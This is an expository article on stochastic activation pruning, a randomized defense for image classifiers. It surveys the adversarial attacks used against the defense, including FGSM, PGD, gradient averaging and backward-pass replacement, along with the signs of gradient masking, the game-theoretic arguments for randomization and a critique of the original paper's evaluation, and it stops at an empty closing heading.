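# Stochastic activation pruning: the defense, the attacks on it and the robustness that remained

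## Adversarial examples and attacks on networks that behave randomly

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) is a defense for neural networks that classify images. It sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero each time the network processes an image, which is meant to make it harder to fool the network with an altered image. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) introduced SAP in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*. The same year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reported an attack that defeated it. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), one author from each paper, later explained in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that this attack had run against a weakened version of SAP, and they supplied a different attack that defeated the real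 one.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Let $x$ be the original image, $x'$ the altered one, $c(x')$ the class the network assigns to $x'$ and $c^*(x)$ the true class of $x$. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example if it is close to $x$ under some measure of distance and $c(x') \neq c^*(x)$. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label a well-known image classifier gave a photograph by altering its pixels by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

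Most work on SAP measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel value:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The attacker may alter every pixel at once, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. Two scales are in use. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner put pixel values between 0 and 1 and call the bound $\varepsilon$. Dhillon and colleagues keep the ordinary range of 0 to 255 and call it $\lambda$. The conversion is $\varepsilon = \lambda/256$, so $\lambda = 8$ is the same bound as $\varepsilon = 0.031$, and $\lambda = 4$ is about $0.016$. (Some authors divide by 255 instead; the difference is negligible.)

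This bound is a narrow convention. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that it matches real threats poorly, since a real attacker has no reason to respect it. They defend it because a classifier that fails even within this bound will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. They also note that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, changes of 0.2 make most images unrecognizable to a person. The usual bound is much smaller, at 0.031.

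Researchers score attacks in two ways that are easy to confuse. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Targeted success rate is the share that the attacker gets the network to classify as a specific wrong class chosen beforehand. If the attacker wants a cat classified as a truck and the network answers "dog", the targeted attack has failed, but the network is still wrong. With a targeted success rate of 50%, robust accuracy could therefore be much lower than 50%.

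### One step or many

Training adjusts a network to lower a loss $L(x, y)$, a number that grows as the network's output for image $x$ moves away from the correct label $y$. An attacker instead holds the network fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss and the rate at which the loss rises for a small change.

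The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, uses this gradient once. It treats the loss as a straight-line function of the perturbation $r$:

$$L(x + r, y) \approx L(x, y) + r^\top \nabla_x L(x, y)$$

Only the last term depends on $r$, and each pixel contributes to it separately. The best choice under the bound is to push every pixel the full distance in whichever direction raises the loss:

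$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The predicted rise in loss is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient values, of which a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Imperceptible changes can therefore have a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in a linear model with $n$ weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though the bound on each input's change stays the same. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst possible perturbation despite using a straight-line approximation. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it raised the error rate of their logistic regression model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

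Deep networks are not linear, and the slope at the original image can be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the permitted range. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many smaller steps and computing the gradient again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

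where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the permitted range.

PGD should be at least as strong as FGSM, because FGSM is PGD with a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image. An attacker with more steps can adjust the direction after each one, and can always fall back on the one-step result. Mądry and colleagues also found that PGD is fairly reliable on ordinary networks. They restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of five test images, and the final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But their networks always gave the same output for the same image, so the gradient at a given point was always the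 same too.

### What the attacker is allowed to know

Published defenses come with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. SAP's threat model is white-box, meaning that the attacker has the network's architecture, its weights and a full description of the defense. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public.

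In a randomized defense, the random values serve as the key. The attacker knows their distribution and can run a copy of the defense as often as they like, but does not know which values the defender will draw when classifying the altered image. Carlini and colleagues accept this as a legitimate secret if the defender draws new values for each classification. They contrast it with a single random vector added to every output, which an attacker could recover by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

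The attacker has to find an image that the network misclassifies under most random draws, including future ones. An image that causes errors across a moderate sample of the defense's possible random states will often cause errors across the rest, even though there may be an enormous number of them.

A proper test of a defense uses an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with full knowledge of that defense. But an adaptive attack can still be weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defenses, nearly all of which had come with adaptive evaluations, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. A defender has to show that no attack works, but an experiment can try only some attacks, so any robust accuracy it measures is an upper bound that a later attack may lower.

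### Why the gradient from one draw misleads

Let $f_r$ be the network with its random values fixed at $r$. An attacker who runs the network once and computes a gradient gets the gradient of $f_r$ for one value of $r$, but the defender will use a different value.

The sign function makes matters worse. Suppose a pixel's gradient is $+4$ in 40% of draws and $-1$ in the other 60%. The average is $+1$, so increasing the pixel raises the expected loss. But an attacker who uses one draw per step will decrease the pixel six times out of ten, because the sign discards the larger size of the positive values. Taking more steps doesn't help, because the pixel keeps drifting in the wrong direction as long as these odds stay the same.

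If the attacker averages ten draws before taking the sign, the average points the right way about 83% of the time, points the wrong way less than 5% of the time, and is exactly zero otherwise. With 25 draws, it points the right way about 97% of the time.

This is gradient averaging, which the literature calls expectation over transformation (EOT). Before each step the attacker computes the gradient under $n$ independent draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and moves along their mean:

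$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y)$$

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the technique to make physical objects that a classifier would get wrong from any angle. The method sampled new random viewpoints and lighting at every step of the optimization. The resulting 3D-printed turtle was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Attacks on a network that behaves randomly need to sample the network's randomness in the same way.

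The number of draws needed depends on the defense and on the bound. *DRIFT* (2025), a paper on a newer randomized defense, reports robust accuracy under PGD with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. At $\varepsilon = 1/255$, going from 5 to 20 draws lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, with only about one point of that coming from the increase from 10 to 20. At $8/255$, the total drop was around 19 points, and the increase from 10 to 20 still accounted for 6.3 of them. An evaluation using only 5 draws would have considerably overestimated the defense's robustness.

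Carlini and colleagues suggest first testing the attack on the network with its randomness frozen at one value. If the attack fails even then, it is probably broken.

### Replacing the backward pass

Noise is one reason a gradient can be useless. Another is that some step in the network has no useful derivative at all, as when a defense rounds numbers off. To compute a gradient, software first runs the network forward and stores the intermediate values, then works backward from the output, multiplying together the derivatives of the layers. Backward-pass replacement, or Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), leaves the forward run alone and swaps the troublesome layer $f^i$ for a smoother substitute $g \approx f^i$ on the way back. With $D$ for the derivative of a layer, and $n$ layers in all,

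$$\nabla_x f(x) \approx Df^n \cdots Df^{i+1} \cdot Dg \cdot Df^{i-1} \cdots Df^1$$

If $g$ is close enough to $f^i$, the product points in a useful direction, even though it is not the exact gradient of either the real network or the substitute. The attacker may need more steps as a result.

Thermometer encoding, another defense from 2018, turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The string changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The defense's creators built an attack for this setting, which left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced the jumps with ramps on the backward pass only, and accuracy fell to 0%. They note in passing that the technique also applies to networks that are already differentiable, where a substitute may give a more useful gradient than the true one.

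Backward-pass replacement gives the attacker a gradient that is incorrect by design. Dhillon and Carlini warn that many attacks therefore do worse with the replacement than without it, unless the attacker applies it very carefully.

### Five signs of gradient masking

A defense can score well because adversarial examples within the bound have become rare, or because they are as common as before and the gradients no longer lead to them. The second case is gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use the term obfuscated gradients when masking follows from the design of the defense, and they found it in seven of nine defenses accepted at one 2018 conference. They list five signs of it:

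1. One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. Since many steps should never do worse than one, the iterative attack has probably become stuck.
2. Black-box attacks, made without access to the network's internals, succeed more often than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so this ordering suggests that the extra information is misleading.
3. Attacks with no bound fall short of 100% success. An unbounded attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class.
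4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Guessing, even with 100,000 guesses, should not beat a guided search.
5. A larger bound does not raise the success rate. Every perturbation allowed under the small bound is also allowed under the large one.

In a transfer attack, a common black-box test, the attacker makes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. Carlini and colleagues recommend starting with the undefended version of the same network, because its gradients are intact and it closely resembles the target.

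Each sign is evidence that an attack has gone wrong. Their absence proves much less, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner said themselves that the list might not cover every case. Other researchers nevertheless came to treat it as a test that a defense could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, answered with a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection. This defense adds random noise, of a strength learned in training, to values such as the network's weights, and its original paper had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues added it to two image classifiers, ResNet50 and DeiT-S, and compared each with the same architecture without noise. All the networks had also trained on adversarial examples. The figures are robust accuracy under ten-step PGD, for the version of the defense with one noise strength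 per layer:

| Network and bound | No noise | Noise, ordinary PGD | Noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% (25 draws) |
| ResNet50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% (25 draws) |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% (5 draws) |

The noise appears to add between 2.5 and 10 points against ordinary PGD, but the noisy networks do worse than the plain ones once the attacker averages gradients. A few of the gains remain after averaging under the weaker one-step attack, but none remain under the iterative attacks, so the argument relies on the iterative results. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding gradient averaging to the checklist, and caution that even the longer list may miss some cases.

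## How stochastic activation pruning works

SAP works on an already trained network. It leaves the weights alone and changes the values that pass from one layer to the next while the network classifies an image.

### Pruning one layer

Each layer of a network takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, forms weighted sums of them and puts every sum through a simple non-linear function. In the networks that Dhillon and colleagues used, this function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The results are the layer's activations $h_1, \dots, h_m$, one for each of its $m$ units. An undefended network passes these on as they are. SAP first does the following:

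1. It gives each unit a probability proportional to the size of its activation, $p_j = |h_j| / \sum_k |h_k|$.
2. It draws $r$ units at random with these probabilities. It draws with replacement, so the same unit can come up more than once.
3. It sets every unit that never came up to zero.
4. It divides each surviving activation by the probability that the unit would survive.

A unit misses one draw with probability $1 - p_j$ and misses all $r$ of them with probability $(1 - p_j)^r$. Its survival probability is therefore

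$$q_j = 1 - (1 - p_j)^r$$

and its new value is

$$\hat h_j = \begin{cases} h_j / q_j & \text{if the unit came up at least once} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A unit sampled four times gets the same value as one sampled once. Each later layer computes its activations from the previous layer's pruned values, and SAP repeats the four steps there with new random numbers. A pruning draw is the full set of random choices made across all layers in one forward pass.

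Suppose a layer has five units with activations 4, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 8, and $r = 5$.

| Activation | Chance per draw, $p_j$ | Survival probability, $q_j$ | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.969 | 4.13 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.763 | 2.62 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.487 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.487 | 2.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | never survives |

If the five draws pick units 1, 2, 1, 3 and 1, the layer passes on (4.13, 2.62, 2.05, 0, 0). If they pick 1, 1, 2, 1 and 2, it passes on (4.13, 2.62, 0, 0, 0). On average, the layer keeps about 2.7 of the five units.

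The division in step 4 keeps each unit's expected value where it was:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat h_j] = q_j \cdot \frac{h_j}{q_j} + (1 - q_j) \cdot 0 = h_j$$

For instance, an activation of 1 becomes 2.05 in 48.7% of passes and 0 in the rest, which averages to 1. The noise is proportionally larger for small activations. Its standard deviation is $h_j\sqrt{(1-q_j)/q_j}$, which is 18% of the activation for the unit at 4 and 103% for the units at 1.

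### Why the averages drift in later layers

The expected values match only until the next non-linear function. Suppose a unit in the following layer subtracts the fourth activation from the third and applies ReLU. In the undefended network the result is $1 - 1 = 0$. Under SAP the difference is still zero on average, but in about 28% of passes only the third activation survives, and the difference is 2.05. Only the fourth survives equally often, giving $-2.05$, which ReLU turns into zero. The unit's average output is therefore about 0.57 instead of 0.

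Small shifts like this occur at every layer, and later layers take the shifted values as input. Dhillon and colleagues therefore claim an exact match in expectation only for a linear network. For real networks they rely on experiments, in which networks with SAP classified unaltered images somewhat less accurately than those without it.

### The sample count

The sample count $r$ controls how much SAP disturbs the network. In the five-unit layer, three values of $r$ give the following survival probabilities, with the value of a surviving unit after each:

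| $r$ | Activation 4 | Activation 2 | Activation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, becomes 8 | 25%, becomes 8 | 12.5%, becomes 8 |
| 5 | 96.9%, becomes 4.13 | 76.3%, becomes 2.62 | 48.7%, becomes 2.05 |
| 20 | over 99.9%, stays at 4.00 | 99.7%, becomes 2.01 | 93.1%, becomes 1.07 |

At $r = 1$ a single unit survives and takes on the layer's total, so almost everything the layer computed is lost. At $r = 20$ the pruned layer is nearly identical to the original. A small $r$ reduces accuracy on ordinary images, while a large one leaves little randomness to hinder an attacker. Dhillon and colleagues state $r$ as a percentage of the layer's width, which can exceed 100% because SAP draws with replacement. To balance the two effects, they compared several values under a one-step attack and chose 100%, or $r = m$, which they call SAP-100.

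SAP-100 draws as many samples as a layer has units, but it can still remove units. In a wide layer, it removes a unit of average magnitude in about 37% of passes, a unit at three times the average in about 5%, and a unit at a tenth of the average in about 90%.

The rescaling has an odd effect on very small activations. When $p_j$ is tiny, $q_j$ is close to $r p_j$, and so

$$\frac{|h_j|}{q_j} \approx \frac{|h_j|}{r p_j} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_k |h_k|$$

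The right-hand side no longer depends on the activation's own size, and with $r = m$ it is the mean magnitude of the layer. If the activations in the example were instead 4, 2, 1.99, 0.01 and 0, which still add up to 8, the unit at 0.01 would survive about once in 160 passes, and its value would then jump to 1.60, the layer's mean. Since $q_j$ is never larger than $r p_j$, an SAP-100 layer sets each unit either to zero or to a magnitude no smaller than the layer's mean. The correction that keeps the averages right therefore also produces rare, large disturbances from units that had almost no influence on the undefended network.

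### Dropout, and why SAP needs no retraining

Dropout, an older technique for training networks, also zeroes random units, but it gives every unit the same chance of removal regardless of its activation. Engineers normally switch it off after training. In the five-unit example, dropout that kept an average of 2.7 of the four non-zero units would remove the unit with an activation of 4 in about 32% of passes, compared with 3% for SAP.

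Randomly dropping an ordinary network's strongest units after training damages its accuracy, because the network was never trained without them. SAP nearly always keeps these units, so Dhillon and colleagues could add it to trained networks without further training. It also works on top of other defenses, such as adversarial training.

They also tested networks trained with dropout and found that leaving dropout on at test time gave little protection. They suspect that dropout training pushes the network towards similar outputs whichever units are missing. If so, a randomized defense needs its random versions to agree on ordinary images and disagree on altered ones, and dropout training removes the disagreement.

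### Averaging many passes

The published algorithm returns the output of one forward pass. In their experiments, however, Dhillon and colleagues classified each image by the average output of several passes, each with its own random pruning. They mention the averaging in one sentence of the experimental setup. Dhillon and Carlini treat averaging as part of the defense and use 100 passes per image, which takes about 100 times the computation of one pass.

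Averaging predictions over several passes recovers accuracy that a single noisy pass would lose. The random error in the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of passes, so 100 passes cut it to a tenth. If each pass in a two-class problem puts all its weight on one class, and 60% of passes pick the right one, the average of 100 passes is right about 97% of the time.

Averaging many passes turns a small majority, right or wrong, into a nearly certain answer, so it can also work against the defender. If an attacker alters the image so that a single pass picks the right class only 40% of the time, the average of 100 passes is right about 2% of the time.

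As the number of passes grows, the averaged classifier approaches a fixed function of the image. This function differs from the undefended network because the shifts that ReLU introduces do not average out. An attacker with an exact copy of the undefended network therefore has a model that is similar but not identical to the deployed classifier.

### The game-theoretic argument

Dhillon and colleagues present SAP as a move in a game. The defender chooses a policy $\pi$, a probability distribution over pruning draws $d$. The attacker, who knows $\pi$, chooses a distribution $\rho$ over perturbations $\delta$ within the permitted bound. One player's gain is the other's loss, and the defender wants the policy that does best against the worst attack:

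$$\min_\pi \max_\rho \; \mathbb{E}_{d \sim \pi,\; \delta \sim \rho}\big[L(f_d(x + \delta), y)\big]$$

In many games of this type, the best policy is a mixed strategy, in which the player chooses at random. In matching pennies, for example, a player who always shows heads loses to an opponent who knows it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Dhillon and colleagues argue that the equilibrium here is generally mixed, and they offer SAP as a mixed strategy.

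Dhillon and colleagues also work out the best one-step attack on the defense, which is FGSM with the gradient averaged over many random prunings.

Later work supports the premise that randomness can help. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved for two-class problems that no equilibrium exists between a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attacker, provided that the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering images. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved that an approximate equilibrium always exists when both sides can randomize.

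Meunier and colleagues illustrate the benefit with points on a line. Half of the points are in class $-1$ and lie at 0. The rest are in class $+1$, split equally between $-1$ and $+1$. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. One classifier assigns class $+1$ to everything left of $-\tfrac12$, and the other to everything right of $\tfrac12$. Each misclassifies a quarter of the points without an attack and all of them under attack. If the defender chooses between the classifiers by coin toss, the attacker can still fool both on the class $+1$ points by moving them to 0. But moving a point away from 0 can fool only one classifier, so the error rate under attack falls from 100% to 75%.

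SAP also has to be a good mixed strategy, and nothing in the paper shows that it is. Dhillon and colleagues set the pruning probabilities by a formula that leaves only $r$ to choose, rather than deriving them from the minimax problem. Pinot and colleagues likewise complain that the SAP paper argues from game theory but backs the argument only with experiments. In its review of randomized defenses, *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classes SAP as noise injection, a group of methods it calls effective in practice but generally without theoretical guarantees. The later attacks on SAP count against the claim of effectiveness. Unlike SAP, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues searches for an equilibrium. It keeps a set of networks and repeatedly adjusts both their weights and the odds of using each one, against an attacker who also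 adapts.

### When randomizing helps

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly what a mixture of classifiers gains. Consider one image and all the classifiers in the mixture. Some share of them is vulnerable, meaning that for each there is some permitted perturbation that fools it. A single perturbation can fool at most some smaller or equal share at once. The difference between the two shares is the matching penny gap. With $R$ for the error rate under the best possible attack,

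$$R(\text{mixture}) = \text{average } R(\text{members}) - \text{average gap}$$

At one extreme, every member is vulnerable but no perturbation fools more than one of them, so a mixture of infinitely many such members has an error rate of zero. At the other extreme, the members' decision boundaries are parallel, so a perturbation that fools the most robust of the vulnerable members also fools the other vulnerable members. The gap is then zero, and the defender would do at least as well by always using the best member.

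For SAP, the members are the versions of the network that different pruning draws produce. The odds of each draw depend on the image, so an attacker can influence them by altering the image, which changes the activations and therefore the survival probabilities. This differs from the randomized ensembles in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), which pick their classifier independently of the input. The formula still applies to SAP if each member is the network with its underlying random numbers fixed in advance, because the image does not affect those numbers.

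Dhillon and colleagues did not measure the gap or anything like it. There is reason to suspect it is small, because all the pruned versions share the same weights and usually keep the same strongest units. A perturbation that fools one version could well fool most of the others.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also showed that with two classes, for any randomized classifier there is a deterministic one at least as robust. It answers $+1$ whenever the randomized classifier's probability of answering $+1$ exceeds some threshold. In the example with points on a line, the coin toss never gives $+1$ more than half the time, so a threshold of one half produces a classifier that always answers $-1$. This classifier can't tell the classes apart, but its error rate under attack is 50%, compared with 75% for the coin toss. The result doesn't contradict that of Pinot and colleagues, because their attacker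 is penalized for each alteration and this one is not.

The two-class result does not extend to problems with more classes, such as CIFAR-10, which has ten. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) constructed data with more than two classes on which the best randomized classifier is considerably more robust than any deterministic one. They also identified three structural conditions that the data must satisfy for randomness to help. A randomized defense for CIFAR-10 could therefore in principle be more robust than every deterministic one, but these results don't show whether SAP is.

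### Averaging undoes much of the mixing

A mixed strategy works because the attacker cannot know which choice the defender will make. The mixture that Pinot and colleagues built therefore draws one classifier for each answer. They contrast this with voting, where the minority's votes don't affect the answer. SAP with prediction averaging is closer to voting, because with 100 passes averaged for each answer, the attacker can predict most answers without knowing any of the pruning draws.

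This alone does not make the averaged classifier less robust than one that draws once. In the example on the line, the two classifiers' scores are $-x - \tfrac12$ and $x - \tfrac12$. Their mean is $-\tfrac12$ everywhere, so the averaged classifier always answers $-1$, which beat the coin toss. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) recommends making a randomized classifier deterministic by fixing a set of random draws in advance and taking a majority vote, partly because this might raise robust accuracy. But averaging can also make a classifier less robust than its worst member, which drawing one member at random never does. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives an example with two members.

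The guarantees for mixed strategies therefore do not apply to SAP as Dhillon and colleagues deployed it. Its predictions are nearly deterministic, but the gradient from any one pass is still random, and this combination can produce gradient masking.

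## The original evaluation and its robustness claims

Dhillon and colleagues presented SAP at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2018. They claimed that SAP makes classifiers more accurate under attack while keeping them well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. Most of their experiments used a one-step attack that averaged gradients over 100 pruning draws, so the attack already accounted for SAP's randomness. An awkward result came from a smaller experiment with a multi-step attack, where adversarial examples computed on the undefended network fooled SAP more often than those computed on SAP itself.

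### One-step attacks on photographs

Dhillon and colleagues began their experiments on photographs by training a ResNet-20, a small 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes through the training images. It classified 89.8% of unaltered images correctly. They then applied SAP after every ReLU and attacked the network with and without SAP, using FGSM at bounds from $\lambda = 1$ to $\lambda = 64$. The undefended network has a single exact gradient for each image, but SAP's gradient varies between random draws, so the attacker averaged it over 100 draws before taking the sign.

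| $\lambda$ | Undefended network | SAP-100 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 89.8% | 83.3% | −6.5 |
| 1 | 66.3% | 78.5% | +12.2 |
| 2 | 56.4% | 72.7% | +16.3 |

SAP-100 was 12.8 points ahead of the undefended network at $\lambda = 4$ but 5.2 points behind at $\lambda = 16$, so its advantage held only for fairly small changes.

Without an attack, SAP-100 loses 6.5 points of accuracy, or about one more error in every 15 images. If this one-step attack at $\lambda = 2$ were the only threat, SAP-100 would raise overall accuracy only when attackers had altered more than about 29% of the images.

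These gains may also be slightly flattering, because Dhillon and colleagues had picked the sample count for SAP-100 under the same one-step attack.

### Up to 1,000 pruning draws

An average of 100 random gradients still contains some noise, so Dhillon and colleagues repeated the one-step attack with different numbers of draws, up to 1,000. SAP-100's accuracy fell as the number of draws increased, but even with 1,000 draws it remained more accurate than the undefended network at $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$.

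They did not make the same claim for $\lambda = 4$, where SAP-100 had been 12.8 points ahead with 100 draws. The extra draws may have removed that lead. More draws kept lowering accuracy, so SAP might do even worse against an attacker with the exact average gradient than it did with 1,000 draws.

The attack was slow. One backward pass through SAP-100 for 512 images took about 20 seconds on eight GPUs, so a one-step attack on those images took about 0.6 hours with 100 draws and about 6 hours with 1,000.

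### Other ways of adding randomness

If randomness alone were enough to protect a network, simpler kinds of noise should have helped too. Dhillon and colleagues tried several on the same ResNet-20 and attacked each version through its own gradients, averaging over draws where the version was random:

- They added random noise with a mean of zero to every weight, or multiplied every weight by a random factor with a mean of one. Neither method made the network more robust.
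- They did the same to the activations, with no more success. Accuracy under additive noise fell quickly as the noise or the bound grew.
- They permanently removed the smallest weights. Light pruning changed little, and heavy pruning damaged accuracy even without an attack.
- They applied SAP's own sampling and rescaling to the weights instead of the activations. Some settings did marginally better than the undefended network at small bounds, but the advantage disappeared at larger ones.
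- They added dropout to the trained network. At low dropout rates it behaved like the undefended network under small changes, but its accuracy fell faster under large ones.

Networks that had trained with dropout were no more robust either, whether or not dropout stayed on during the test.

Dhillon and colleagues called it an open question why SAP worked when the other random methods did not. Their results fit with SAP making adversarial examples rarer, but SAP may also only make the gradient harder to estimate from the draws available to the attacker. Attacks that use the defense's own gradients cannot distinguish these explanations, because accuracy under attack would be higher in either case. Testing SAP on adversarial examples generated from the undefended network could have helped, since those examples do not depend on the noisy gradients, but Dhillon and colleagues reported such a test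 only for SAP-100.

### SAP with adversarial training

Adversarial training puts adversarial examples into the training set so that the network learns to classify them correctly. Dhillon and colleagues trained a second ResNet-20 on a mixture of 80% ordinary images and 20% adversarial examples at $\lambda = 2$, generated with the network from the previous pass through the data. This network classified 75.0% of ordinary images correctly, 14.8 points below the original network. The one-step attack reduced its accuracy little further, to 72.9% at $\lambda = 1$, 70.9% at $\lambda = 2$ and 67.5% at $\lambda = 4$.

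Adding SAP-100 to this network slightly reduced its accuracy on ordinary images, to 74.1%, and made little difference at small bounds. But at $\lambda = 16$ and $\lambda = 32$, the combination was 7.8 and 7.9 points more accurate than adversarial training alone.

Dhillon and colleagues described the benefits of the two methods as additive, which is hard to reconcile with their results for each method alone. SAP-100 had helped the original network at $\lambda = 1$, 2 and 4, but it added little to the adversarially trained one at these small bounds. At $\lambda = 16$ it had reduced the original network's accuracy, but it helped the adversarially trained one. The experiments don't show why the combination behaves differently. The bounds where SAP-100 helped the adversarially trained network are also large. The usual bound for CIFAR-10 is $\lambda = 8$, and the network had trained on changes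 of only $\lambda = 2$.

The calibration comparison covers the original network, the adversarially trained network, and each of them with SAP-100. The original network without SAP was poorly calibrated at every bound above zero. The other three remained well calibrated up to $\lambda = 4$, and at larger bounds the adversarially trained network with SAP had confidence closest to its accuracy. The results for the SAP networks again depend on how well the attack works, because a stronger attack could produce many more errors, and the networks might be confident in them.

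### Atari games

Dhillon and colleagues also tested SAP on agents that play Atari video games. The agents used a double deep Q-network, which takes the last few screen images as input and estimates the long-term reward of each possible move. Dhillon and colleagues trained an agent for 100 million steps on each game, then added SAP-100 without further training. The attacker altered the screen images the agent received.

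The figures below show how much more or less reward the agent earned with SAP-100 than without it, under the same conditions:

| Game | No attack | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | −12.2% | +10.4% |
| Asterix | −33.4% | +13.3% |
| BankHeist | −59.2% | +131.7% |
| BattleZone | −65.8% | −22.0% |
| BeamRider | −15.8% | +164.5% |
| Bowling | −4.5% | +3,425.9% |

At $\lambda = 2$, 4 and 8, every reported change was a gain, ranging from 7.4% to 1,760%. Five of the 18 entries for these bounds are blank.

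Without an attack, SAP reduced the agents' rewards in every game, and by more than half in BankHeist and BattleZone. Dhillon and colleagues claimed that SAP preserves the accuracy of an already trained network, but it reduced these agents' performance much more than the image classifier's.

The largest gains are weaker evidence for SAP than their size suggests, because they are relative to an undefended agent whose score may have collapsed. In Bowling, the agent with SAP earned about 35 times as much under attack as the agent without it. With no attack, it earned 95.5% of the undefended agent's score. Unless the attack improved the SAP agent's play, the undefended agent must have fallen to less than 3% of its normal score. Dhillon and colleagues gave no absolute scores, on the grounds that the units of reward are arbitrary, so for the games with smaller gains, readers cannot tell whether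 SAP kept the agent playing well or only made it fail slightly less badly.

### Several steps, and examples from the undefended network

Athalye and colleagues later wrote that the SAP paper had tested the defense only with a single step. The published version does contain an iterative attack. Dhillon and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step and took $\lambda$ steps. They ran this attack in three ways:

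| $\lambda$ | Undefended network, own gradients | SAP-100, own gradients (10 draws a step) | SAP-100, examples from the undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

SAP looks much less effective in the last column than in the middle one. At $\lambda = 4$, it lost only 6.6 points to the attack in the middle column, while the undefended network lost 58.8. The examples in the last column came from a network without SAP, and SAP-100 lost 32.5 points to them, almost five times as many as to the attack on SAP itself.

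The transfer attack worked better than the direct attack, which is a sign of gradient masking. An attacker with full access to SAP can also craft adversarial examples on the undefended network by switching off the pruning, because SAP adds no weights. Robust accuracy at $\lambda = 4$ was therefore at most 50.8%, and the 76.7% figure mainly reflects how poorly the direct attack worked.

A careful attacker would try both methods on each image and keep whichever example succeeded, and Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring defenses this way. The table does not show how often both attacks succeeded on the same image, so SAP-100's accuracy against this combined attack can only be given as a range. At $\lambda = 4$ it was between 44.2% and 50.8%, assuming that images misclassified without an attack stayed misclassified under both.

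The transfer result also weakens the case for SAP over adversarial training. Under the one-step attack at $\lambda = 2$, SAP-100 had an accuracy of 72.7%, compared with 70.9% for the adversarially trained network. Adversarial examples from the undefended network reduced SAP-100's accuracy to 67.0%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Dhillon and colleagues did not report an iterative or transfer attack on the adversarially trained network.

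### Their explanation: cost and noise

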